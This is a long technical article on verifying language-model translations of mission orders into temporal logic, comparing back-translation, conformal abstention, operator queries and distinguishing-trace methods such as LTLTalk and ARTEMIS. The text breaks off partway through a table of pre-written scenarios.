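The restatement "search the harbour and then the airfield" adds an order that the original formula, F h ∧ F a, does not require. The second translator might write the restatement as F a ∧ (¬a U h) or F(h ∧ F a). In either case, the solver can return the trace ∅, {a}, {h}, ∅, in which the airfield is searched first. This trace satisfies the original formula but not the new one, so the software can show the operator the template sentence instead of the restatement.

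The second translator will often be wrong, but discarding a restatement does little harm. In tests by Bayat and colleagues, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recovered an equivalent formula from 69% of the benchmark's sentences when given worked examples. As a second translator on that benchmark, it would have rejected about three in ten sound restatements. Without worked examples, it succeeded on 48% of instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions. Success fell as the formulas became more complex, so short orders should cause fewer false alarms.

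A match between the two formulas doesn't show that the operator understood the restatement. If the formula is ¬v U c and the restatement uses "until", the second translator will probably write ¬v U c again, even though the operator reads "until" in its looser sense. The test also doesn't check whether the original formula matches the order. An accurate restatement of a wrong formula should pass, and the operator still has to reject the formula.

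### Timeline pictures

Showing the operator a picture avoids some of these problems with wording. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend ltl2timeline, which draws an LTL formula as a timeline. For F h ∧ F a, the timeline could show a harbour marker and an airfield marker that each slide freely between the start and end of the mission. Adding ¬a U h would add a bar labelled "not at the airfield" from the start to the harbour marker. An operator who wants the harbour visited first can look for that bar.

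A timeline should also make a missing "always" easier to see. Newcomb and Ochoa's example, (f ∨ ¬a) → X e, concerns only the first two steps of a trace. On a timeline of the whole mission, such a rule would occupy the start and leave the rest blank.

But a still picture has to show the markers in some order. If the harbour marker is to the left of the airfield marker, the operator may read that as a required sequence, just as people hear "and" as "and then". Drawing both arrangements side by side would avoid this. Cherukuri and colleagues planned to generate their diagrams with fixed rules instead of a neural network, so that they would be correct by construction. They also considered adding written notes to example traces.

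### Studies with readers

Halili and colleagues taught students LTL and then had them interpret formulas with and without descriptions written by a language model. This comparison separates what the descriptions contribute from what students can work out alone. The researchers then revised their prompt based on what they had learned and assessed the quality of the new explanations. The classroom comparison therefore applies only to the original prompt.

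Two of the same researchers worked on a follow-up, *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL* (Kung, Punuru and colleagues, 2026). It describes a pilot and a classroom study of students who translated formulas into English with help from a language model's explanations. The students had a more active role than the earlier readers because they had to write the restatement themselves and couldn't simply accept a fluent one.

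Both studies concern what a formula means, but an operator has to decide whether the formula matches an order, and may never have studied LTL. A student could use an explanation to interpret a wrong formula correctly and still have no reason to think it wrong, because the exercise contains no commander's order to compare it with. Better comprehension would help an operator, but measuring it wouldn't show how many faulty formulas the operator would reject.

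Newcomb and Ochoa have non-experts in mind, but they measured the models' translations, not the readers' understanding. They gave 15 requirements from public software documents to six models, five times each, and graded the resulting 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The most common fault, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. For instance, under one requirement the person who started a call could talk and everyone else could only listen, but many translations covered just one of the two roles.

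Each formula came with an explanation of a paragraph or two. Newcomb and Ochoa found these especially helpful for difficult translations, but they had already written their own formula for every requirement, so they knew what to look for. They didn't score the explanations for accuracy or try them on non-experts. Their recommendation of timelines is also untested.

Cherukuri and colleagues outlined an experiment closer to what an operator needs. One group of students would receive only formulas, while another would also receive written and graphical explanations. Both groups would pick out every trace that satisfies each formula. A student who read "and" as "and then" would wrongly reject the trace ∅, {a}, {h}, ∅ for F h ∧ F a, because a occurs before h. To test back-translation, researchers would have to pair each formula with a commander's order, make some pairs mismatched, and count how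 many mismatches people catch with each kind of restatement.

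## Letting software accept, query or refuse a translation

Comparing every restatement with its order takes time, and operators will still miss some faults. Software could direct their attention by estimating which formulas are likely to be wrong. It could accept the formulas that look sound and, for the doubtful ones, either ask somebody or refuse to give a formula. Researchers call this refusal abstention.

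*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that accepts or refuses the output of an existing translator. The tool gives each translation a suspicion score and accepts it only if the score is at or below a threshold it sets using examples with known answers. It needs only the instruction and the translator's output, so it works with commercial models whose internals are secret. It also doesn't use the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that a standard measure based on those probabilities failed to identify errors in formal translations.

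### Scoring a translation

The back-translation score estimates how far the formula's meaning is from the instruction. For STL and LTL, GPT-5.2 restates the formula in English without seeing the instruction. GPT-5.4 then compares the restatement with the instruction and gives marks out of 100 for logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. If A is the average mark as a fraction, the score is

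S_bt = 1 − A.

A formula that software can't parse scores 1. One STL translation got marks of 95, 92, 100 and 95, so its score was 0.045 and the tool accepted it. In another, the translator had attached a time limit to the wrong part of the formula. That translation got only 40 for time limits and scored 0.318, so the tool refused it.

The agreement score measures how much the translator's output varies. The translator handles the same instruction five times, with some randomness, and software groups the equivalent formulas. If the largest group has m members, the score is

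S_sc = 1 − m/5.

If three of five translations of the harbour order omit the required sequence and two include it, the score is 0.4. If all five omit it, the score is 0, the same as if all five were right. The definition also doesn't require the formula under review to belong to the largest group.

The tool averages the two scores. If the harbour formula had a back-translation score of 0.2 and an agreement score of 0.4, its combined score would be 0.3.

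### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, somebody collects n instructions with known formulas and runs them through the translator and the scoring. Let W(τ) be the number of these examples that have a score of τ or less and a wrong translation. For a risk budget α, the threshold is the largest τ for which

(W(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 200 examples and a 10% budget, the rule tolerates 19 wrong translations, because (19 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just under 10% and (20 + 1)/(200 + 1) is over. In effect, the software sorts the examples from least to most suspicious and raises the threshold until raising it further would let in a twentieth wrong translation.

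The added 1 in the numerator allows for the new instruction, whose translation may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that if we mixed the new instruction with the 200 examples, held out each of the 201 in turn and set the threshold on the rest, at most 20 would have a wrong translation that the tool accepts when they are held out. If the new instruction comes from the same mix as the examples, it is equally likely to be any of the 201, so the chance that the tool accepts a wrong formula for it is at most 20/201.

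The proof works for any score, because a poor score only leads to more refusals. But the guarantee is an average over the sets of examples that somebody might have collected, so a threshold based on one particular set can let through more than 10%.

Sometimes no threshold meets the budget, and the tool refuses everything. This happened on STL with the agreement score alone. Five attempts can produce only a few different scores, so many translations tie, and the threshold has to admit all of a tied group or none of it. The published figures imply that the lowest-scoring group contained 161 wrong translations out of 600 examples, so no budget below 27% could be met. Collecting more examples would hardly help, since the share of wrong translations in that group would stay about the same.

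### How well the scores work

Wang and colleagues measure each suspicion score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong translation has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong translation scores higher than every right one.

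The researchers tested GPT-5.2 on STL and LTL, with twenty worked examples in the prompt. They also tested LLaMA-3-8B, a smaller model they had trained to translate into SpaTiaL, a logic for the positions of objects over time.

| Logic | Wrong translations before selection | Score | AUROC | Accepted at a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 48% | Agreement | 0.655 | 0% |
| STL | 48% | Back-translation | 0.634 | 28.0% |
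| STL | 48% | Combined | 0.706 | 34.7% |
| SpaTiaL | about 15% | Agreement | 0.867 | 85.7% |
| SpaTiaL | about 15% | Back-translation | 0.871 | 74.8% |
| SpaTiaL | about 15% | Combined | 0.920 | 88.9% |
| LTL | about 55% | Combined | 0.712 | 0% |

The combined score does best because its two parts catch different errors. On STL, 77.8% of translations were wrong when repeated attempts disagreed, but 37.5% were still wrong when the attempts agreed. Back-translation can expose a few of those consistent errors. Having GPT-5.4 compare the STL formula directly with the instruction gave an AUROC of 0.630, and restating the formula first was only slightly better. GPT-5.2 wrote both the STL formulas and their restatements, so shared habits may have hidden some errors.

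On LTL, the tool refused every instruction at the 10% budget when a single threshold covered all levels of difficulty. With a separate threshold for each level, the only level it refused entirely was instructions with at most two propositions, where 64.9% of translations were wrong. Nearly all of these errors came from confusing one operator with another or applying an operator to the wrong part of the formula. An order as short as "Report any launcher you see" would fall into this group, so a short order isn't necessarily safe to leave unchecked.

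The threshold rule kept the average risk within the budget, or within one standard error of it, in all 18 combinations of difficulty and budget on STL. A standard conformal threshold, which is designed to include right answers rather than exclude wrong ones, exceeded the budget in 13 of the 18.

### What a 10% budget permits

The budget limits the share of all instructions that the tool both accepts and gets wrong. Refusals don't count as errors, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be much higher than the budget.

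Of 1,000 STL instructions, GPT-5.2 mistranslates 480. The tool accepts 347 translations, and an error budget of 10% of all instructions permits 100 of those to be wrong, or 29% of the accepted formulas. If the tool accepts all 100, it also accepts 247 correct translations and refuses 273 correct and 380 wrong ones. On SpaTiaL, where the tool accepts 889 translations in 1,000, the same budget permits about 11% of accepted formulas to be wrong.

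A useless score can meet the same guarantee. If the tool accepted 208 of the 1,000 STL translations at random, about 100 would be wrong, which is within the budget even though nearly half of the accepted formulas are wrong. With a perfect score, it could accept 620: all 520 right translations and 100 wrong ones. It actually accepted 347, about a third of the way from the random figure to the perfect one.

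Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish the total risk from the average risk per accepted case. They recommend limiting the total when there is a fixed allowance for harm, and the average when every accepted case should be low-risk. An operator about to launch on an accepted formula needs a bound on the average, which Wang and colleagues don't provide. Bai and Jin's method can provide one, and it can also weight errors differently, so a formula that sends the vehicle into the village could count for more than one that lengthens its route. They tested the method on drug discovery, health predictions and language models, but not on mission formulas.

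### Unfamiliar instructions

The guarantee assumes that new instructions come from the same mix as the examples. To detect those that don't, Wang and colleagues screen each instruction before translation. Software converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures its average distance from the most similar instructions in a reference set. It then compares this distance with those of m other familiar instructions:

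p = (1 + number of the m that are at least as distant) / (m + 1).

The tool rejects an instruction if p is below 0.05. With m = 50, as in the tests, this happens when at most one of the 50 is as distant as the new one. On average, this screen rejects at most 5% of familiar instructions.

The screen detects only some changes in the instructions. Wang and colleagues set a threshold on STL instructions with at least four propositions, then used it on instructions with three. The share of translations that were both accepted and wrong was 15.1%, above the permitted 10%, and the screen did not change it. When they set the threshold on instructions with three propositions and used it on longer ones, the share was 12.3%. The screen cut this to 7.6% but rejected a quarter of the instructions.

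These are small changes, since all the instructions come from one benchmark. A commander's orders would differ more from the benchmark, and the screen might well reject most of them. To avoid that, a unit would have to calibrate the tool on a few hundred of its own orders, each paired with an already validated formula.

### Asking the operator

A tool can also ask for help when it is unsure. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, build a formula one symbol at a time, where a symbol is an operator, a bracket or a proposition:

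1. GPT-4o proposes the next symbol ten times. Software discards invalid answers, merges synonyms and counts the rest.
2. The software keeps every answer whose frequency reaches a threshold, which it sets using 200 orders with known formulas. If only one answer remains, it adds that answer to the formula.
3. If several remain, a second model, DeepSeek v3, goes through the same process, and the software keeps only the answers that both models support.
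4. If there are still several, the user chooses one. If none is right, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

In ten rounds of 20 test orders, the results were close to the targets:

| Target | Correct translations | Orders with a question for the user | Orders with a question, without the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 36% |
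| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 36.5% |

When the tool always used GPT-4o's most frequent answer without requesting help, 87.4% of its translations were correct. The second model therefore saved the user a lot of work.

The guarantee assumes that the user picks the right answer whenever the tool offers it. But the tool asks about the next symbol in an unfinished formula. For the harbour order, it might ask whether an opening bracket or h should follow F. The bracket can lead to F(h ∧ F a), while h leads to F h ∧ F a. Few commanders could answer that, though most could say whether the vehicle has to visit the airfield after the harbour. Questions about brackets are likely, because misplaced brackets were the models' most common error.

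The tool also missed its targets on unfamiliar orders. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated it on delivery tasks and tested it on communication, exploration and conversation with people. With a 95% target, only 79.5% of translations were correct, and the tool asked the user about 3.5% of the orders. The correct translation was often missing from one or both models' lists. An operator who sees few questions therefore can't conclude that the orders resemble those used for calibration.

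### The costs of asking and refusing

The two tools' results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.2 made far more errors on the STL benchmark than GPT-4o did on the delivery tasks. When a tool refuses an order because it is uncertain, somebody has to write the formula by hand or reword the order. On STL at a 10% budget, that would be necessary for about two orders in three.

Rewording an order until the tool accepts it also weakens the guarantee, because each attempt is another chance for the tool to accept a wrong formula. The reworded orders are not a fair sample of the original mix either, since they all come from orders that were difficult for the tool.

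Answering a question takes less work than writing a formula, but the operator may answer wrongly. Wrong answers do less harm when questions are rare. If operators answered wrongly on a third of the orders that involved a question, the error rate at the 99% target would rise by about 1.3 percentage points with the second model and about 12 points without it.

In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), the software restates every formula, and the user either accepts it or describes what is wrong, for up to ten rounds. On 500 requirements, this raised the accuracy of strong models from about 89% to between 98.0% and 99.2%. The smallest model barely improved, from 6.8% to 7.8%, because it couldn't make use of the corrections. Asking every time can reveal errors in high-confidence translations, which a tool that asks only about low-confidence ones would miss. But the operator has to read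 every restatement carefully, including the many that are correct.

### When models agree on the wrong formula

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The overlap was greater between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Newcomb and Ochoa found the same problem in translation, where different models often reversed the same "if–then" in the requirement about overriding an automatic control mode.

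Commercial tools use agreement between translations as a measure of confidence. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a service that compares chatbot answers with a company's rules. Several models translate the text into logic, and the confidence score is the share of them that produced equivalent translations. The customer sets a minimum score. When the score falls below it, the service shows up to two competing readings, and AWS suggests asking the user which one is meant. A score of 1.0 means that all the models agreed, but they may all be wrong.

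Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, tested how safe it is to accept the most common translation. They translated security requirements for cloud computing several times each and had experts judge the results. In 5 of 20 cases, the formula from the largest group of equivalent translations was too permissive.

Their alternative uses the disagreements. A solver ranks the candidate formulas from strictest to loosest, and a language model determines how far they can safely be relaxed. In the harbour order, F a ∧ (¬a U h) is the strictest reading of "then". The next, F(h ∧ F a), also allows missions that visit the airfield both before and after the harbour. The model classifies such missions as obeying or violating the order. If it classifies them as violating, the software keeps the stricter formula. Otherwise, the software moves on to F h ∧ F a and has the model classify missions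 that visit the airfield only before the harbour.

The formula becomes over-permissive only through a mistaken "yes", since a mistaken "no" leaves it stricter than necessary. None of the 20 formulas chosen this way was over-permissive. When the researchers instead asked the same model to judge each candidate as a whole, it approved an over-permissive formula in 5 cases and rejected every candidate in 6. In a further test of the method on 152 requirements, however, at least three choices were over-permissive. The method also hasn't been tried on mission orders, where an over-restrictive formula can be dangerous too.

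### Whose reading counts as correct

Wang and colleagues count a translation as correct if it matches the benchmark's reference formula. In the benchmark, 114 instructions appear with conflicting references, so the same translation can be marked right in one place and wrong in another. The STL and LTL instructions also use placeholders such as "prop_1" for propositions. A low suspicion score is therefore no evidence of whether c means that the whole convoy has left or only the lead truck.

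The tool accepted an LTL translation of one ambiguous instruction, "if at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)", as F prop_1 → G ¬prop_2. Suppose prop_1 means that an alarm sounds and prop_2 that the vehicle is in the village. If the alarm sounds at any point in the mission, the formula forbids the vehicle to be in the village even before the alarm. Many commanders would mean the ban to start with the alarm. The back-translation score was only 0.043, because the restatement closely followed the instruction's wording.

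Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty. One of their orders tells a robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while" making a delivery. This could mean the delivery may begin at any time, or only once the robot has reached the street. They accepted the reading they had intended and counted the other as an error. They warn that the tool may perform worse if the person who supplies the examples reads ambiguous orders differently from the person who later uses it. A unit that calibrates such a tool on one commander's orders may therefore have to recalibrate it when another takes over.

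## Test scenarios that separate one reading from another

A commander can settle what an ambiguous order means without reading a formula. Software describes a possible mission, such as "the vehicle visits the airfield, then the harbour, then goes home", and the commander says whether that mission would obey the order. Each answer rules out every candidate formula that is inconsistent with it.

### Why a single trace is easier to judge

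An operator who approves the faulty harbour formula, φ = F h ∧ F a ∧ (¬v W c), approves every trace it allows, and there are 390 of these even with only four steps. Judging a single trace means deciding about only one course of events, and the commander doesn't need to know logic if the software describes the trace in plain words. The software also finds the awkward cases. People rarely found these when Hurley and colleagues had them draw their own paths.

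Surveys of people who know or are learning temporal logic support this. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues asked students and researchers to decide whether a trace satisfied a formula, describe a formula in English, or write a formula for an English sentence. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
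|---|---|---|---|
| Students of automated planning, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students of automated planning, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers, mostly from a symposium on temporal logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Engineering students before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Engineering students after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Every group did best with traces, but the participants were comparing traces with a formula. A commander who compares a trace with an intention has no notation to misread, but may never have thought about the case the trace describes.

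The way software displays a trace also matters. In one round of *Little Tricky Logic*, students saw traces as sets of letters, like {a, c}, and thirteen answers showed that the notation had confused them. Later rounds used pictures instead. A commander should likewise see a sentence or a map rather than the sets.

### Distinguishing traces

A distinguishing trace is one that one candidate formula allows and another forbids. For candidates φ₁ and φ₂, it satisfies

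(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂).

A model checker can find such a trace the same way it tests whether a formula is satisfiable. The search should include D, the known facts about the mission, so that the commander never has to judge an impossible event. The commander accepts or rejects the trace, and the software discards the candidate that conflicts with that decision.

The correct formula, φ*, adds the requirement ¬a U h to φ. Every mission that satisfies φ* therefore also satisfies φ, so a scenario that separates the two must satisfy φ ∧ ¬φ*. One example is the trace ∅, {a}, {h}, ∅, in which the vehicle visits the airfield first. If the commander rejects this mission, φ does not match the commander's intent, because φ allows it.

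If the search finds no distinguishing trace, the two formulas are equivalent for this mission and there is nothing to ask. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* gives the example of a simulated taxi. "Eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver them" are different formulas, but the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up.

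The idea also works for computer programs. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes software that narrows its translations of a programmer's description to two, then finds a concrete case where the two differ. In one example, they differ only when the item inserted into a collection is null (empty). The programmer only has to decide what should happen in that case.

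### Four questions for nine candidates

The harbour order has nine candidate formulas, which come from combining three readings of "then" with three of "until". Software that compares two candidates at a time is guaranteed to eliminate only one per answer, so nine candidates can take eight questions. The harbour candidates overlap, which reduces the number slightly, but badly chosen pairs and traces could still require six.

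Four well-chosen questions are enough:

| Question | Mission | Trace | If accepted | If rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airfield, harbour, airfield again | ∅, {a}, {h}, {a}, {c} | Ask question 2 | "Then" means F a ∧ (¬a U h) |
| 2 | Airfield, then harbour | ∅, {a}, {h}, {c} | "Then" means F h ∧ F a | "Then" means F(h ∧ F a) |
| 3 | The convoy never leaves, and the vehicle avoids the village | ∅, {h}, {a}, ∅ | Ask question 4 | "Until" means ¬v U c |
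| 4 | The convoy leaves, and the vehicle then crosses the village | ∅, {h}, {a, c}, {v, c}, {c} | "Until" means ¬v W c | "Until" means G ¬v |

Questions 1 and 2 test only "then", because the convoy leaves and the vehicle stays out of the village, which satisfies all three readings of "until". Questions 3 and 4 test only "until", because the vehicle visits the harbour and then the airfield, which satisfies all three readings of "then".

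A commander who means φ* gives three answers, rejecting the mission in question 1, skipping question 2, and accepting the missions in questions 3 and 4. No method can guarantee to single out one of nine candidates in fewer than four answers, because three yes-or-no answers have only eight combinations.

The realisability check can remove the three candidates with ¬v U c before anyone questions the commander. Question 3 then becomes unnecessary, and the remaining six candidates need at most three questions.

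The software should ask the commander "Would this break your order?" rather than "Is this what you want?", because the formula has to state what the order allows, including things the commander doesn't expect to need. A commander asked whether they want the mission in question 4 may reject it because the vehicle has no reason to cross the village, and the software would then adopt the permanent ban, G ¬v.

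### Comparing candidates in pairs: LTLTalk

LTLTalk, an early system of this kind, teaches commands to a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up coloured objects. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, describe what happens when the robot doesn't understand a command such as "take one red item from (7,4)":

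1. The user steers the robot through one successful run.
2. The software derives failed runs from it. It assumes that the user didn't continue after finishing the task, so every shorter version of the run must be a failure. It also assumes that the user picked up nothing unnecessary.
3. A solver finds up to five formulas that accept the successful run and reject the failed ones. It prefers short formulas whose terms resemble the words of the command.
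4. The software takes the two highest-ranked candidates and builds a small world, with a short run in it, on which they disagree. The user accepts or rejects the run, and the process repeats until one formula remains.

For the red item, the software had four candidates: take one red item, take one item of any colour, take every red item, or cross water before taking every red item. It showed the robot taking a green triangle, and the user rejected this, which ruled out "any colour". It then showed the robot staying dry and taking one of two red items. The user accepted, which ruled out both candidates that required every red item.

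Gavran and colleagues ran LTLTalk five times on each of ten tasks. It found the intended formula in 38 of the 50 runs, asking an average of 2.4 questions per task. Before asking any questions, it ranked the intended formula first in only 15 runs. The intended formula was among the five candidates in 38 runs, the same number in which LTLTalk found it, which suggests that the questions worked whenever the list included the right formula and that the failures came from lists that omitted it.

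Ten of the twelve failures involved two tasks whose formulas were longer than the software's limit. When the researchers raised the limit, LTLTalk learned one of them but still failed on "get one item from (1,2) and one from (3,1)". The command doesn't specify an order, but any demonstration has to visit one place first, and LTLTalk returned a formula that required the demonstrated order. This is the opposite of the error in φ, which omits a required order. A second demonstration solved the problem.

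### Splitting the order and halving the list: ARTEMIS

Language models can generate hundreds of candidate formulas for one requirement, too many to compare in pairs. ARTEMIS, a system from Stanford University and NASA's Ames Research Center, is designed for lists this long. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) combines three techniques.

The language model first translates the requirement into structured English, a restricted form in which every sentence has one fixed translation into logic. The version mainly used, FRETish, has separate fields for when a rule applies, what triggers it, and when the response must happen. "Upon" refers to the moment a condition becomes true, and "whenever" to every moment when it is true. "Report any launcher you see" could become "upon launcher, the vehicle shall eventually report" or "whenever launcher, the vehicle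 shall eventually report". If the vehicle reports a launcher once and then keeps it in view without reporting again, it satisfies the "upon" rule but breaks the "whenever" rule.

Structured English also produced better candidates than direct translation into logic. A formula is plausible if an expert would accept it as a reading of the requirement. With ten attempts per requirement, ARTEMIS found a plausible formula for 1.57 times as many requirements as the best competing method when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as many when both used GPT-4.1.

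ARTEMIS then asks about one fragment of the requirement at a time. One of its test requirements concerns an autopilot that must pull up when a sensor reading exceeds a limit, provided that nothing has failed. A candidate for the whole requirement is

G(¬fail ∧ limit → X pullup).

Suppose nothing fails and the reading exceeds the limit only at the first step. The whole formula then reduces to X pullup, "pull up at the next step", while a candidate that requires an immediate response reduces to pullup. To separate the two, ARTEMIS can leave out the sensor and the failures and show only when the aircraft pulls up. Similarly, the harbour questions about "then" leave out the convoy.

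Before asking about traces, ARTEMIS has the user confirm that the fragments cover the whole requirement. Mendoza and colleagues treat this as negligible work because it takes only ordinary reading. But a user can overlook a missing fragment, just as an operator can overlook a missing clause in a restatement. If the model drops "then" from the harbour order at this stage and the operator doesn't notice, the later questions may never reveal the omission.

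Finally, ARTEMIS picks traces that divide the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. If n_allow(t) candidates allow trace t and n_disallow(t) forbid it, the software looks for the trace that maximises

min(n_allow(t), n_disallow(t)).

If every trace splits the list in half, narrowing 1,000 candidates to one takes about ten questions. In an example from the paper, three questions narrow nine readings of "latch an autopilot pullup" to one, while pairwise comparison could take eight. An even split isn't always possible. If no trace satisfies more than one candidate, each rejection removes only one.

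For the harbour order, the mission that splits the candidates most evenly is one in which the vehicle visits the airfield, the harbour and the airfield again while the convoy stays put. Four candidates allow it and five forbid it. But asking about one word at a time is better here, because this mission would make the commander think about the searches and the convoy together, and the worst case would still be four questions.

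Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements in five datasets, covering a medical ventilator, robots in the nuclear industry, aircraft control, an indoor positioning system, and a mixture of driving, robotics and electronics. Given the same candidates, ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces per requirement, while LTLTalk's method needed as many as 93. The advantage was smaller when the list of candidates was short. ARTEMIS took 19 seconds on average to generate its traces, but the slowest case took about 40 minutes, which could be too long before a launch.

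A bigger problem was that Gemini hadn't produced a plausible formula for 31 of the 218 requirements (14.22%) after 1,000 attempts. Before testing the traces, the researchers added expert-written formulas to the lists, which an operator wouldn't have, so the figure of 11 applies to lists that contain a correct formula.

### Starting from every short formula

Roy and Huang, who wrote *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, avoid relying on a translator's list. Their software, published in November 2026, generates every formula up to a chosen size from a given set of propositions, apart from some redundant forms. It then works as follows:

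1. The user labels some initial traces as acceptable or unacceptable. The software keeps every formula that agrees with all the labels.
2. It takes one of the shortest surviving formulas as its current guess and compares it with another survivor.
3. If the two are equivalent, it discards the other formula without asking anything. If not, it shows the user a trace on which they disagree.
4. The user's label removes every formula that disagrees with it. If the guess is among them, the formula it was compared with becomes the new guess.
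5. The software stops when it can't distinguish the guess from any survivor.

For example, a delivery robot may be required to deliver each object before picking up another. The formula G(pickup → F deliver) requires a delivery after every pickup, but also allows the robot to pick up two objects and then make one delivery. A user who rejects the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} rules out this formula.

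The user can also give hints. The software prompts the user to say whether something is missing, forbidden, unfinished, in the wrong order or repeated the wrong number of times, and the user can then describe the problem. The hint "Every pickup must be followed by a delivery" doesn't fully specify the delivery task, but it narrowed the search enough to cut the number of labels from 20 to 16.

Roy and Huang prove that the software finds a formula equivalent to the intended one if the intended formula is within the size limit, every label is correct, the software compares all the surviving formulas, and its search for distinguishing traces is complete. In tests, the software found all 36 target formulas. For the 20 targets where any sequence of events was possible, it needed an average of 6.2 labels after ten initial ones. For the 16 targets in simulated worlds such as an office and a taxi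 service, it needed an average of 2.5, because the rules of each world make many formulas equivalent.

The software succeeded less often when it compared its guess with only three other formulas before stopping. It then succeeded in as few as 64 of 100 runs without a simulated world and 40 of 80 with one. Wrong hints did no lasting harm if the software used them only to decide which formulas to compare first, but the success rate fell to between 54% and 74% if it used them to exclude formulas.

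The size limit is a serious restriction for mission orders. The targets had at most seven symbols, with a negated proposition counting as one, and the researchers set each limit just above the target's known size. Raising the limit from eight to nine symbols increased the number of formulas from about 5 million to 31 million. The harbour formula can be written with 11:

(¬a U (h ∧ F a)) ∧ G(¬v ∨ c).

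At the same rate of growth, a limit of 11 would mean more than a billion formulas, even without the fourth proposition this formula needs. The two halves are much easier to learn separately. The search rule has six symbols and the village rule has four, and the software learned six-symbol targets in about a second, so an operator could apply the method to one sentence of the order at a time.

### What one wrong answer does

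In both recent evaluations, a program answered the questions instead of a person. Mendoza and colleagues' program accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula. Roy and Huang's program also knew the target, and they leave incorrect labels to future work. The counts from both evaluations therefore show how many answers the methods need when every answer is right.

One wrong answer always removes the right formula, because the right formula disagrees with that answer. Suppose a commander means φ* but accepts the mission in question 1: airfield, harbour, airfield. This is an easy slip, since the mission does include a visit to the harbour followed by one to the airfield. The software discards all three candidates that contain ¬a U h, including φ*. The commander then answers the other questions correctly and gets

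F(h ∧ F a) ∧ (¬v W c).

This formula allows the vehicle to visit the airfield before the harbour, as long as it returns to the airfield afterwards. If the road to the harbour runs through the airfield, the planner may send the vehicle that way. The software has no evidence of a mistake, because the final formula is consistent with all of the commander's answers.

The researchers surveyed by Greenman and colleagues misjudged about one trace in twelve. If a commander erred independently at that rate on each question, the chance of getting all three answers for φ* right would be 77%. With 11 questions, it would be 38%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often commanders misjudge traces against their own intent, but they show that asking fewer questions reduces the risk of error as well as the work.

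Software could catch some mistaken answers by testing the same issue again with a different trace. After question 1, it could describe a mission in which the vehicle visits the airfield, returns to base, and then visits the harbour and the airfield. Each of the nine candidates either accepts both missions or rejects both, so different answers would reveal a mistake. A commander who misunderstood the first description might also misunderstand the second, so it helps to state the early visit explicitly: "The vehicle enters the airfield before it has been to the harbour."

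### Mistakes that every candidate shares

A trace distinguishes the candidate formulas only if at least one allows it and at least one forbids it. If all the candidates wrongly allow a trace, or all wrongly forbid it, the software never presents it for review.

All nine harbour candidates forbid the vehicle to go straight to the airfield when fog closes the harbour, so a trace that shows it doing so can't distinguish between them, even if the commander would want that behaviour. The commander could therefore answer every question correctly and still get a formula that makes the mission impossible in fog.

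The questions also can't reveal that every candidate is wrong. Each distinguishing trace satisfies some of the remaining candidates and violates others, so at least one survives either answer. Software that starts with nine wrong formulas will end with one wrong formula, and the commander's answers will seem to confirm it. That makes the 31 requirements without a plausible candidate worrying.

Generating more candidates with the same model may not help, because the candidates tend to share errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes having the model translate each requirement into two specially constructed languages. The languages differ so much in structure that the model can't reuse its work from one in the other, which makes it less likely to repeat an error.

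*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) shows that for some formulas, no finite set of labelled traces can rule out every alternative. F h is a simple example. Suppose the commander has judged a hundred traces, the longest with 50 steps. The formula "reach the harbour within the first 50 steps" agrees with F h on all of them. A longer trace would separate the two, but a formula with a later deadline would still agree with F h on that trace. Roy and Huang's size limit avoids this problem by leaving only finitely many formulas to consider.

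Testing the surviving formula on random missions is a weak safeguard. Roy and Huang tried this with the wrong formulas that resulted from comparing only three alternatives at a time. In the simulated worlds, 60 random runs exposed 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 runs exposed 21. The undetected formulas differed from the intended ones on at most about one random run in 500. But a planner doesn't choose routes at random, and it may choose the forbidden route if that route is the shortest.

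### Scenarios written beforehand

The commander's staff can look for mistakes shared by all the candidate formulas by writing their own scenarios before anyone translates the order. Each scenario describes a possible mission and states whether the commander would accept it. Once the formula is ready, software checks whether it allows the acceptable missions and forbids the others. Because the staff base the scenarios on the commander's purpose rather than on the candidates, they can include cases on which all the candidates agree.

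For the harbour order, the staff might write these:

| Scenario | Staff's verdict | Trace | Verdict of φ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle searches the whole harbour, then the airfield | Accept | ∅, {h}, {a}, ∅ | Allows |
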